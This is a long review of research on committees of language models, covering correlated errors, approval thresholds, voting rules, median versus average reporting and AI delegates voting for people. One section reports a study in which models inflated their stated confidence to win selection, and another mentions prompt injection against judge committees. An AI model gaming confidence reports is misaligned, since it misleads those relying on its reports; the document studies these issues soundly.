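Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that no way of combining the votes can get below this limit if the voters are equally accurate, every pair is equally correlated and errors don't depend on which answer is correct. But the limit also assumes that each new member shares the same $W$. A member that runs the code in question or looks up the source has information the others lack, and may be right where they are wrong.

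### How correlated the errors are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effective number for nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged 1,000 items in each of four tests. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they picked the likelier of two explanations, and in RewardBench, they picked the better of two responses.

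| Test | Error correlation | Effective votes | Panel right | Best judge right | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat the best judge only on MNLI, by two items out of 1,000. Weighting each judge by its accuracy barely changed the results, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation on MNLI to 0.46. Using models from different companies didn't help much either. On MNLI, the correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for other pairs. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

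Unanimity was also much weaker evidence than the jury theorem implies. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a formula for two-answer questions. Under that formula, about one in 2,000 unanimous verdicts is wrong when nine independent advisers are each right 70 percent of the time. Kohli's judges were unanimous on 319 MNLI items and wrong on 29 of them, or one in eleven.

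The answer key may account for some of the correlation on the language tests. A judge counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators were divided. If the models all apply a stricter definition of "contradiction" than people do, the test counts that different reading as a shared error. Because the key came from people's answers, it also affects the comparison with people, whose effective number was about twice as high. However, RewardBench has more clear-cut answers, and its correlation was the highest of the four.

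Models also tend to make the same mistake when they are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, although random errors would coincide only a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. One possible reason is that a strong model mostly misses questions with a very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key, and other strong models would miss those too.

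*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) found even closer agreement among 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. The paper doesn't define this figure exactly. If it is the share of mistaken models that chose the most common wrong option, it overstates the agreement, because any question that only one model missed counts as 100 percent.

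A majority vote of all 15 models scored 0.843, compared with 0.905 for the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though for nearly every question at least one model had the right answer. Manrique and colleagues attribute the failure to correlated errors and conclude that consensus can't make answers more reliable. Correlation matters, because independent models with the same average accuracy would have scored about 0.98. But the committee also gave Gemini the same vote as two models that scored below 0.6. The average member scored 0.746, so the vote was almost ten percentage points better than a model picked at random. The paper doesn't report how a smaller committee of the strongest models would have done.

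Even judges of similar accuracy may gain almost nothing from voting together. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small open models check answers against a reference solution, with each judge making 64,824 judgments. They then tried all ten possible juries of three from the five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61 percent of the time and its strongest member 89.55 percent, a gain of 0.06 points for three times as many model calls. Three independent judges of that quality would have reached about 97 percent. Some of the shared errors may again come from the answer key, since a program marked the answers and could misread unusual formatting.

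Models also share errors when they forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but those figures come from other questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

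Asking one model several times helps least. For their July 2026 study, *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, checking mathematical solutions, reviewing code and telling true answers from common misconceptions. Repeated votes by one model at a temperature of 0.7 had a median latent correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three such votes barely reduced the loss from errors. Open models from different families had an average latent correlation of about 0.6. For two models that are each right 80 percent of the time, that corresponds to an ordinary error correlation of about 0.37, close to Kohli's figures.

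### How many approvals to require

A committee that approves or rejects proposals doesn't have to decide by majority. It can accept a proposal after a single approval, insist on unanimity or set any threshold in between. A high threshold keeps out bad proposals but also rejects more good ones. Li and Hai measure the cost of requiring $k$ approvals as

$$L_k = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{good}) + \kappa\, P(\text{accept} \mid \text{bad})$$

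The weight $\kappa$ combines how common bad proposals are with how much harm accepting one does. If half the proposals are bad and accepting a bad one does five times as much harm as rejecting a good one, $\kappa$ is 5.

The table covers five agents that each approve 80 percent of good proposals and 20 percent of bad ones. It compares independent votes with votes that follow the one-factor model at a latent correlation of 0.6.

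| Approvals required | Good rejected, independent | Bad accepted, independent | Cost, independent | Good rejected, correlated | Bad accepted, correlated | Cost, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 6% | 0.35 | 16% | 16% | 0.96 |
| 4 | 26% | 0.7% | **0.30** | 27% | 9% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% | 0.67 | 45% | 4% | **0.63** |

If the votes are independent, four approvals are strong evidence, and requiring a fifth would reject most of the good proposals. If errors are shared, when one agent approves a bad proposal, three others often do too. Requiring a fifth approval then excludes more bad proposals, and it rejects fewer good ones because the agents also tend to approve the same good proposals. A designer who assumed independence would therefore set the threshold too low. If rejecting a good proposal is instead five times as bad as approving a bad one, shared errors lower the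 best threshold from two approvals to one.

In this example, majority rule is barely better than rejecting everything, which would give a loss of 1. Both of its error rates are 16 percent, but one type of error is worse than the other.

Li and Hai tested this approach on real votes. They estimated each model's approval rates and the correlations between models from half of the items, chose a threshold for each committee, and measured the cost on the other half. They multiplied the costs by 100 and averaged them over values of $\kappa$ from 0.25 to 4:

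| How the threshold was chosen | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Always a majority | 60.25 |
| Lowest expected cost, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Lowest expected cost, using the measured correlations | 50.77 |

Including the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41 percent of cases, but more than four fifths of the improvement came from taking the costs into account. A designer with too few labelled cases to estimate correlations can still get most of the improvement by considering the costs alone. The estimates and the test used items from the same four benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller on new kinds of cases.

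Demanding unanimity can also backfire if errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. Li and Hai show that overwhelming approval can then be weaker evidence of quality than a moderate majority. For instance, a forged document that exploits a weakness common to all the models might get five approvals out of five, while a genuine one usually gets four. In Li and Hai's data, the average correlations were nearly equal, at 0.58 for good cases and 0.60 for bad ones, but the two sometimes differed for individual pairs of models.

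### Where committees still help

Positively correlated errors reduce the benefit of voting but don't always remove it. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three methods of classifying speakers at city council meetings were right 84.7, 85.2 and 86.7 percent of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7 percent. Between 24 and 30 percent of each method's errors were unique to it, so the other two could outvote it on those. If the errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

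A committee's vote usually does not beat its best member. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible group of three from 30 models and had each group vote on 356 difficult exam questions. The vote beat the group's best member in 10 percent of the 4,060 groups.

That comparison favours the single model because the best member is chosen on the same questions used to score the vote. When Kim chose the best member on half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 19 percent of groups. A designer with no labelled questions can't identify the best member, so a vote is a reasonable protection against picking a poor one.

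Committees can also be harder for outsiders to manipulate. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that committees of judges resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material they assess) better than single judges. Because the majority decides, an attacker has to find a text that fools several models at once, which is easier when the models share weaknesses.

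Letting unsure members abstain might also help. Karge proves that a group can approach certainty if its members learn how reliable they are from feedback and vote only when confident enough. The proof assumes that their private errors are independent, and Karge tested the result in simulations, not with language models. Abstention would do little about a misconception that all the models hold confidently.

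### Choosing members for their errors

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if models' errors were independent, the best committee of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a less accurate model can be the better addition. Suppose one model is right 80 percent of the time. If we add a second model that makes exactly the same errors, plus any third model, the majority is still right 80 percent of the time, because the two identical voters always decide the result. If we instead add two models that are right only 75 percent of the time but make independent errors, the majority is right 86 percent of the time.

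Turkmen and colleagues build a committee one member at a time. They start with the most informative model and then repeatedly add the candidate $j$ with the highest value of

$$I(Y; X_j \mid X_S)$$

Here $Y$ is the correct answer, $X_j$ is the candidate's vote and $X_S$ are the votes of the members already chosen. The expression, called conditional mutual information, measures how much the candidate's vote would reduce the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the members' votes are known. A model whose vote can almost always be predicted from those votes scores near zero, however accurate it is.

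One test of the method used medical exam questions turned into yes-or-no questions, with 12 models to choose from. A committee of five chosen by accuracy alone included four OpenAI models and had an error rate of 17.0 percent. In a typical run, the new method chose the two strongest models, GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, and added Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although these three were right only 73 to 77 percent of the time. The committees it chose had an average error rate of 16.3 percent. On a broader set of exam questions, committees of six chosen by the new method had an error rate of 14.1 percent, compared with 14.9 percent for those chosen by accuracy.

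These gains are small, and they came from a learned rule rather than a plain majority vote. The researchers used labelled examples to learn which answer was more likely after each pattern of votes, so stronger models could count for more. Twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns, too many to learn from about 6,700 examples, and the full committee did worse than a smaller one.

Looking for disagreement alone is a mistake, because weak models disagree with strong ones mainly by being wrong more often. A version of the method that rewarded accuracy and penalised similar votes chose Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano as its second and third members, although both were right only about 66 percent of the time, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3 percent. Kim found the same problem in standard diversity scores. One of them, the share of questions that two models don't both get right, had a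 0.99 correlation with the group's average error rate. Choosing the most diverse group by that score would mostly mean choosing the least accurate one.

After Kim adjusted for accuracy, the share of questions that two members both got wrong was the most reliable sign that a group would gain less from voting. But this measure was only slightly better than chance at predicting which groups would beat their best member, so it is more useful for ruling out poor combinations than for finding good ones.

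Whether two models come from the same company is an unreliable guide to whether they share errors. In the medical test, OpenAI's models had latent correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 with one another and about 0.4 to 0.5 with other companies' models. Kohli found only a small difference between same-company and different-company pairs, and Li and Hai found no clear difference after adjusting for ability and task. The larger gap in the medical test may be due to its inclusion of several closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions.

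A designer therefore needs to compare the models' errors on the task itself. With a few hundred labelled cases, the designer can start from the most accurate model, add whichever candidate most improves the committee's decisions, and stop when no candidate improves them. The designer should use a separate set of cases to test whether the committee beats its best member, because a search through many combinations will usually find one that wins by luck.

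## Which voting rule or decision procedure to use for a group of models

A committee of models needs a way to turn its members' answers into one decision. The members can vote, talk until they agree, average their numerical answers, or let one model decide. The choice of voting rule has made little difference to accuracy on multiple-choice questions. It has a much larger effect on what an agent can gain by exaggerating and how much damage a faulty agent can do.

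### Single deciders and plurality votes

*An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) surveyed 52 systems in which language models work together. Most either let a single agent decide, with a title such as "judge", "leader" or "planner", or took a plurality vote. One added up numerical payoffs instead. None of the systems that voted used a ranked rule such as Borda.

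*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a later review of 141 studies of debating models published up to mid-2025, found a similar pattern. The group decided together in 52 percent of the 151 designs reviewed, and a judge decided in 39 percent. Of the 97 designs with a defined method for settling on the final answer, 46 percent used a majority vote, 21 percent had the models discuss until they reached consensus and 4 percent took an average. Motger and colleagues conclude that developers mostly follow convention and seldom compare the alternatives.

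Zhao and colleagues compared voting rules using eight models that are now old. Ten copies of one model separately ranked the answer options for each exam question, and a program combined the rankings. MMLU has four options per question and MMLU-Pro has ten. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

| Procedure | GPT-4, MMLU | GPT-3.5, MMLU | Llama 3 8B, MMLU-Pro |
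|---|---|---|---|
| One ballot drawn at random | 75.6 | 60.8 | 21.3 |
| One agent decides after reading the ballots | 82.1 | 64.7 | 23.8 |
| Plurality | 82.5 | 65.9 | 22.2 |
| Borda | 81.9 | 65.6 | 24.5 |
| Instant runoff | 81.9 | 65.6 | 22.6 |
| Highest total of numerical scores | 80.7 | 63.0 | 18.9 |

Zhao and colleagues tested six ranked voting rules on eight models and three sets of questions. In 20 of the 24 pairings of model and question set, all six rules scored within one percentage point of each other, and the widest gap was 2.3 points. Each committee consisted of copies of one model, which probably agree on their first choice most of the time, leaving few questions where the rules could produce different winners. Committees of different models might show larger gaps, but the study didn't test any.

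The agent that read the other ballots before deciding did worse than a plain plurality vote in 18 of the 24 combinations, even though it used an extra model call. It was also easy to mislead. When the researchers showed it random ballots, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 64.7 to 36.9 percent with GPT-3.5 and from 82.1 to 70.9 percent with GPT-4.

However, plurality was poor at ruling out the worst options. Borda was better at this, so it may suit a committee that has to draw up a shortlist.

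### Voting, consensus or a judge

In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues had three copies of Llama 3, a 2024 open model, discuss questions in the role of experts. Under the consensus procedures, the discussion ended once enough agents agreed with the current answer. Under the voting procedures, the agents talked for three rounds, wrote separate final answers and voted on them.

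With the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, consensus scored an average of 2.8 points higher than voting on three knowledge tests, while voting scored an average of 13.2 points higher than consensus on three reasoning tests. Kaesberg and colleagues therefore recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. But voting's average advantage comes almost entirely from two tests, murder mysteries (MuSR), where it scored 26.4 points higher, and reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0), where it scored 13.1 points higher. On MuSR, the small model had trouble following the prompt when it worked alone or by consensus. The 70-billion-parameter version did not have this trouble, and voting no longer scored higher.

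Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, a master's thesis that appeared online in July 2026, adds a mathematics test and a judge. The judge is a new agent that reads the three final answers and writes its own. These are the scores of the larger model, out of 100:

| Test | One model, reasoning step by step | Voting | Consensus | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
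| MMLU (knowledge) | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 72.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 42.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 65.7 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 82.9 |
| MuSR (reasoning) | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | 26.7 | 12.0 | 23.2 | 19.2 |

A single model that reasoned step by step beat all three group procedures on five of the seven tests. On mathematics, voting scored less than half of what the single model did. The judge did best on StrategyQA, and each procedure led the other two on at least one test. Many of these gaps are only a few points, on samples of 150 to 375 questions run three times, so they are a weak basis for matching procedures to tasks. One of the thesis's takeaways recommends voting for knowledge and consensus for logic, which is the reverse of the pattern in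 its results.

The large gap on SQuAD 2.0 is more reliable because it appeared with both model sizes. Some questions in the dataset have no answer in the text, and the small model did better on those with consensus. A wrong answer can win a vote if one agent proposes it and others find it plausible, whereas consensus requires several agents in a row to accept it.

Voting groups also talked for longer, averaging 3.4 rounds compared with 1.4 for consensus groups. In a separate test on StrategyQA, accuracy tended to fall slightly as agents talked for more rounds before voting, so discussion length may explain part of the difference between voting and consensus.

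Approval voting failed for another reason. On MMLU, 59 percent of these discussions ended without a decision because the agents approved so many answers that they kept tying. Capping the number of approvals would be an obvious remedy.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, isolated the final step by applying different procedures to the same stored answers. They used 81,390 sets of eight answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and had a judge rank the reasoning behind each answer. A majority vote was right 63.8 percent of the time and the judge's favourite 69.0 percent. Combining the two did best, at just under 71 percent. In the combined procedure, the answer in place $i$ of the judge's ranking has the weight

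$$w_i = (k-i)^t$$

where $k$ is the number of answers in the set. The program adds up the weights of identical answers and picks the highest total. With $t=0$ every answer counts equally, which is an ordinary vote, and a larger $t$ gives the judge more influence. Values of $t$ from 2 to 4 worked best.

The judge helped most when the right answer was present but outnumbered. When more than 62.5 percent but not all of the model's answers to a question were right, following the judge instead of the majority lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. The judge's advantage over the majority was 13.5 points with two answers, where voting can't improve on a single answer because any disagreement is a tie. With 14 or more answers, the advantage was no longer clearly above zero.

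These sets of answers were unusual because the prompts steered successive attempts towards different options. An answer picked at random was right only 42.5 percent of the time, and voting alone added 21 points. In the same researchers' test on 2,450 medical questions, a single answer was right 39.9 percent of the time, and a vote among five answers added only 1.2 points. A discussion followed by a judge added another 1.1 points but used more than twice as many tokens as the vote. A judge may therefore improve accuracy less in an ordinary committee than the larger experiment suggests.

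Voting also depends on agents being able to give the same answer. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) describes medical diagnosis with more than 100 possible diseases, where majority voting was only 1.8 points better than the best single model. With so many possible answers, agents seldom give the same one. A judge can still compare answers that only one agent has given.

### Averages, medians and exaggeration

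When agents report numbers, the procedure has a large effect on their incentives. Suppose five agents estimate a quantity at 40, 50, 55, 60 and 70. The average and the median (the middle value) are both 55. If the last agent reports 100 instead of 70, the average rises to 61 and the median stays at 55. By reporting 145, that agent could bring the average up to its own estimate of 70.

The other agents can exaggerate too. If reports must lie between 0 and 100 and each agent wants the average as close as possible to its own estimate, then in one stable outcome the two agents with the lowest estimates report 0, the two with the highest report 100 and the middle one reports 75. The average is still 55, but none of the five reports is honest, so anyone using them to judge how far the agents disagree would be badly misled.

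When agents choose a single number, taking the median of their votes is strategy-proof if every agent prefers results closer to its own ideal value. If the number of agents is even, the designer must also always take the lower of the two middle values or always take the higher.

Averaging the two middle values brings back the incentive to exaggerate. If four agents favour 40, 50, 60 and 70, the result is 55. The agent that favours 60 can raise the result to 60 by reporting 70, because the middle values are then 50 and 70.

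The median also doesn't make an agent report its true belief if the agent wants a different result. In the first example, suppose the agent whose estimate is 50 works for a seller and wants the highest possible figure. It can report 100 and move the median from 55 to 60. That report misstates its belief, even though it is a sincere report of its preference.

Using the median to get honest reports makes the result slightly less accurate when no agent's reports are far off. If five agents make independent errors that follow a bell curve around the truth, the median's typical error is about 20 percent larger than the average's. But if one agent occasionally reports a wild number, the median can easily be more accurate than the average.

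### Confidence that buys influence

Some systems give confident agents more votes or pass on only the most confident answers. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how models report their confidence when those reports decide which two of six agents are selected. Models that had already stated their confidence reported it again under different payoffs. When the payoff depended only on selection, reported confidence was 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when the question was repeated neutrally, and 95.8 percent of eligible agents raised their reports past the cutoff.

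A penalty for inaccurate confidence reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6 percent still crossed. The reason is that the penalty grows gradually while selection is all or nothing. If being selected is worth $b$ and overstating confidence by $d$ costs $\eta d^2$, an agent just below the cutoff gains by exaggerating whenever

$$b > \eta d^2$$

With $b = 0.04$ and $\eta = 1$, exaggeration pays for any agent less than 0.2 below the cutoff.

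Zhou and colleagues address this by deducting the value of being selected from the selected agents' reward, so that only accuracy counts. In a test where models could look up the expected payoff of each report, 75.3 percent crossed the cutoff under the penalty alone and 2.1 percent once the deduction applied. Also deducting the loss to displaced agents lowered this to 0.8 percent. The prompts spelled out the payoffs, so the experiment shows that models respond to a stated incentive but doesn't show whether they would inflate their confidence without one. A designer who can't check answers and adjust rewards would do better to count votes equally.

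### Consistency, manipulation and truth

A group often has to estimate several quantities that depend on each other. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and total output (GDP). The third figure must be the product of the other two.

| | Output per worker | Workers | GDP |
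|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | €116,000 | 25 million | €2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | €87,000 | 39 million | €3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,756 billion |
| Median | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,900 billion |

Each expert is consistent, but the medians are not, because €106,000 times 26 million is €2,756 billion. Averages have the same problem.

Dietrich and List prove that, when three or more quantities are linked in this way, no rule can avoid this conflict if it accepts every set of consistent estimates, always produces a consistent result, treats all agents alike and favours neither side when the group is split between two views. Under any such rule, some agent can sometimes move the result for one quantity towards its own estimate by misreporting. They count this as manipulation whether or not the agent would want the side effects on the other quantities.

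One solution is to take medians only for the basic quantities and calculate the rest. In the example, the group would adopt medians of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers, which give a GDP of €2,756 billion. The result is consistent, and an expert who cares only about one basic quantity cannot gain by misreporting it. But an expert who cares about GDP can. Expert 1, who believes GDP is €2,900 billion, can report 27 million workers instead of 25 million. This raises the median to 27 million workers and GDP to €2,862 billion, closer to Expert 1's figure. The method works best when the agents care about the basic quantities themselves and it is clear which quantities are basic.

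The conflict also disappears if the agents rank in the same order, from lowest estimate to highest, on every quantity. The same agent then gives the median estimate for every quantity, so the medians are that agent's estimates, which are consistent. A designer can't count on this, and it isn't true of the three experts.

Dietrich and List also examine when the median is correct. If agents err independently, and each has a less than one-half chance of overestimating and a less than one-half chance of underestimating, the median becomes almost certain to be exactly right as the group grows. This requires each agent to give the exact value some of the time, so the result suits grades and rounded figures better than fine measurements. If shared evidence sometimes misleads every agent, accuracy stays below some limit however large the group, as in majority votes with shared errors.

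### Models that choose the rule themselves

A developer might leave the choice of rule to the model that combines the answers. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested what happens when GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommend one of five options to two people who have rated them all. In one case, the ratings were:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
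| First person | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total rating, 10, but the first person would be unhappy with it. Option D has the highest minimum rating, because both people rate it 4. When Du gave the models permission to choose how to combine the ratings, GPT and Qwen picked C, and Claude picked D.

Du ran 600 cases like this with randomly generated ratings and 600 with real film ratings. The table shows how often the models' recommendations had the highest total. Nearly all the other recommendations had the highest minimum.

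| Ratings and instructions | GPT | Claude | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings, no instruction about the rule | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Random ratings, model authorised to choose | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Film ratings, no instruction about the rule | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
| Film ratings, model authorised to choose | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

In the first row, GPT appears to strongly favor the highest total, but it doesn't with film ratings. The models had no stable rule of their own. Repeating a prompt changed the recommendation in 8 percent of cases for GPT, 10 percent for Qwen and 20 percent for Claude. The models picked the correct winner in all 1,500 trials in which Du told them which rule to apply, so an inability to apply the rules doesn't explain the differences.

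When users kept the choice of rule, the models made a recommendation in only one of 3,600 conflicting cases. In the rest, they almost always explained what each approach would select and asked which one to use. A designer can get predictable results by naming the rule, or reserve the choice and have the model ask. The experiment covered only pairs of people with numerical ratings, but a model that combines the answers of a larger committee has at least as much room to choose a rule.

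### How the procedures compare

The voting rules differ little in accuracy, so the choice can depend on how well they resist false reports and faulty agents. The table assumes the other agents are honest.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Gain from a false report | What one bad agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Close to the other ranked rules | Possible, by abandoning a hopeless favourite | Cancel one honest vote |
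| Borda | Close to plurality, better for shortlists | Possible, by ranking a strong rival last | Cancel up to three honest ballots with four options |
| Instant runoff | Close to plurality | Possible, but hard to find without seeing the ballots | Change a close elimination |
| Average | Good if errors are symmetrical and moderate | Available to almost any agent that disagrees with the result | Move the result as far as the limits on reports allow |
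| Median | Slightly lower with such errors, better with wild ones | None, under the conditions above | Move the result to a neighbouring estimate |
| Unanimous consensus | Varies by task | Possible, by holding out | Block a decision |
| Single judge | Best when right answers are outnumbered | Possible, by overstating a case | Decide everything, if it is the judge |

The figure for Borda comes from comparing two options. An honest ballot that ranks X first and Y second gives X a lead of one point over Y. A bad ballot that ranks Y first and X last gives Y a lead of three points, which cancels three of those honest ballots. With the same four ballots, X would lead under plurality by three votes to one.

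This may help explain a result that surprised Zhao and colleagues. When they replaced more and more of the ten voters with agents that voted at random, plurality held up well compared with the more elaborate rules. The single decider failed first, and most of the voting rules kept their accuracy until about four of the ten voters were random.

But random voters are a mild test. Suppose six honest agents split 4–2 between the right answer and a wrong one. Four random votes will usually leave the right answer ahead, but four agents that all back the wrong answer will make it win 6–4. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) considers agents that may behave in any way, and reports an accuracy of 71 for a system that scores every answer, 64 for one that needs two thirds of the votes to accept a leader's proposal, and 50 for one that needs a majority. However, the researchers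 assumed how good the leader's proposal would be in the two voting systems, and much of the gap follows from that assumption.

Plurality is a sensible default for a committee that answers multiple-choice questions, because it is simple, about as accurate as the alternatives, and hard for one faulty agent to overturn. If there are only a few possible answers, the designer should also test a judge on labelled questions and combine its ranking with the vote if that improves accuracy. When the committee has to produce a single number, taking the median from an odd number of agents is usually safer than averaging, unless the designer trusts every agent and needs the extra accuracy of an average. Borda is risky when the agents can see each other's ballots and have a stake in the result, because it is so easy to manipulate.

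## Language models that vote on behalf of people

An AI delegate is a model that votes on behalf of a particular person. It can understand the question perfectly and still cast the wrong ballot, because the right ballot depends on what that person wants. A model that casts its own vote on a committee can also be wrong, but it can't misrepresent anyone. Researchers have proposed AI delegates for citizens who don't vote and for small investors who ignore company votes. One public website already lets people send agents to deliberate for them.

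### Two meanings of faithful representation

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, a Google DeepMind study by Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), distinguishes a digital clone from a digital representative. A clone behaves exactly as the person would in every situation, while a representative only has to lead the group to outcomes worth as much to the participants as those the person's own behaviour would have produced.

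For a single ballot, let $d$ be the delegate's ballot, $b$ the ballot the person would have cast, $P_{-i}$ everybody else's ballots and $f$ the voting rule. The two standards then come down roughly to

$$d = b \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(d, P_{-i}) = f(b, P_{-i})$$

A delegate that swaps a person's two least favourite options fails the clone standard but usually meets the outcome standard. Jarrett and colleagues think the clone standard is too strict, because a person's writing style may not affect the decision. It can also be too lenient, because small errors can compound over several rounds of discussion.

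The outcome standard is a weak test in a large election because one ballot hardly ever changes the result, so even a delegate that voted at random would nearly always pass. Jarrett and colleagues avoid this by judging a representative on its worst mismatch across a class of decision procedures. Testing a delegate against every possible combination of other ballots would have a similar effect. Under plurality, for any two options, some combination of other ballots makes the voter decisive between them, so the delegate would have to vote for the person's real first choice to pass.

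Errors can also cancel out across a group. If one delegate votes for B on behalf of a supporter of A, and another votes for A on behalf of a supporter of B, the tally is correct even though both people were misrepresented.

### A test with written critiques

Jarrett and colleagues tested the outcome standard on data from 1,662 group discussions in the United Kingdom. In each discussion, three to five people wrote opinions on a political question. A mediating model drafted a consensus statement, each person critiqued it, and the mediator revised the draft. The researchers trained two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write the critiques. Each model's input was the person's opinion on the question and that person's opinions and critiques on other questions. The test used people and questions not in the training data.

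The researchers then replaced either one participant's critique or everyone's with critiques written by the models. A separate model predicted how strongly the participants would agree with the revised statement. Critiques from the trained models lowered predicted agreement little or not at all, while those from untrained versions of the same models lowered it significantly.

Replacing only one critique is an easy test. A second model compared the revised statements with the originals, and its ratings were about the same whichever model had written the critique. Jarrett and colleagues attributed this to the mediator, which tends to disregard outliers. The quality of the critiques mattered more when the models replaced the whole group.

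One participant supported a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model reproduced that worry. The smaller one produced a generic reply that agreed with the draft and said it captured the nuances of the issue. A person's past opinions and critiques were much more useful for predicting their critique than demographic facts alone.

No real participant judged the new statements. The models also had a lot of information to work from, because people still wrote their own opinions. Jarrett and colleagues intend such representatives for simulations that help improve decision procedures, and do not advocate using them in place of people.

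### Two ways to spend a city budget

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024; final version in *EPJ Data Science*, February 2026) compared models' ballots with real ones. Much of the study concerns participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how a city should spend a sum of money. The study's main finding depends on the difference between two counting rules.

The standard rule, utilitarian greedy, goes down the list of projects from most to fewest votes and funds each one the remaining money can cover. The method of equal shares first divides the budget equally among the voters. It also starts with the most popular projects, but funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their own shares.

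Suppose ten voters have 100,000 francs to spend, so each has a share of 10,000. The table gives amounts in thousands of francs.

| Project | Cost | Supporters | Supporters' combined shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| New square | 90 | Voters 1–6 | 60 |
| Garden | 40 | Voters 6–10 | 50 |
| Bicycle racks | 30 | Voters 1–4 | 40 |

The greedy rule funds the square, which has the most votes, and this leaves too little money for anything else. Under equal shares, the square's six supporters can't afford it. The garden's five supporters pay 8,000 francs each, and the racks' four supporters pay 7,500 each. Both smaller projects are funded, and 30,000 francs remain for other cheap ones.

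Suppose that AI delegates vote for voters 1 and 2 and wrongly leave out the square. The square drops to four votes, the garden comes first with five, and greedy funds the garden and the racks instead of the square. The result under equal shares doesn't change, and the garden and the racks could each lose a supporter and still win. In this example, it takes more errors to change the result under equal shares than under greedy, though three mistaken votes for the square would do it by making the square affordable.

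### How well models predicted the votes

Majumdar and colleagues report 363 emulated elections, which combine different models, ballot formats, voter descriptions and counting rules. They are based on five real votes: the US national elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, and a survey and a binding vote from a 2023 budgeting campaign in Aarau, Switzerland. The six language models, all now old, were GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, GPT-3, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B. Each model received a voter's characteristics, such as age, political views and, in Aarau, the kinds of project the voter favoured.

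To compare two ballots, the researchers took every pair of options that the person's ballot put in an order and checked whether the model's ballot put them in the same order.

| Vote | People | Options | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| US elections | 17,010 | 2 | 84.5% |
| Aarau survey | 3,314 | 5 | 28.0% |
| Aarau binding vote | 505 | 33 | 5.7% |

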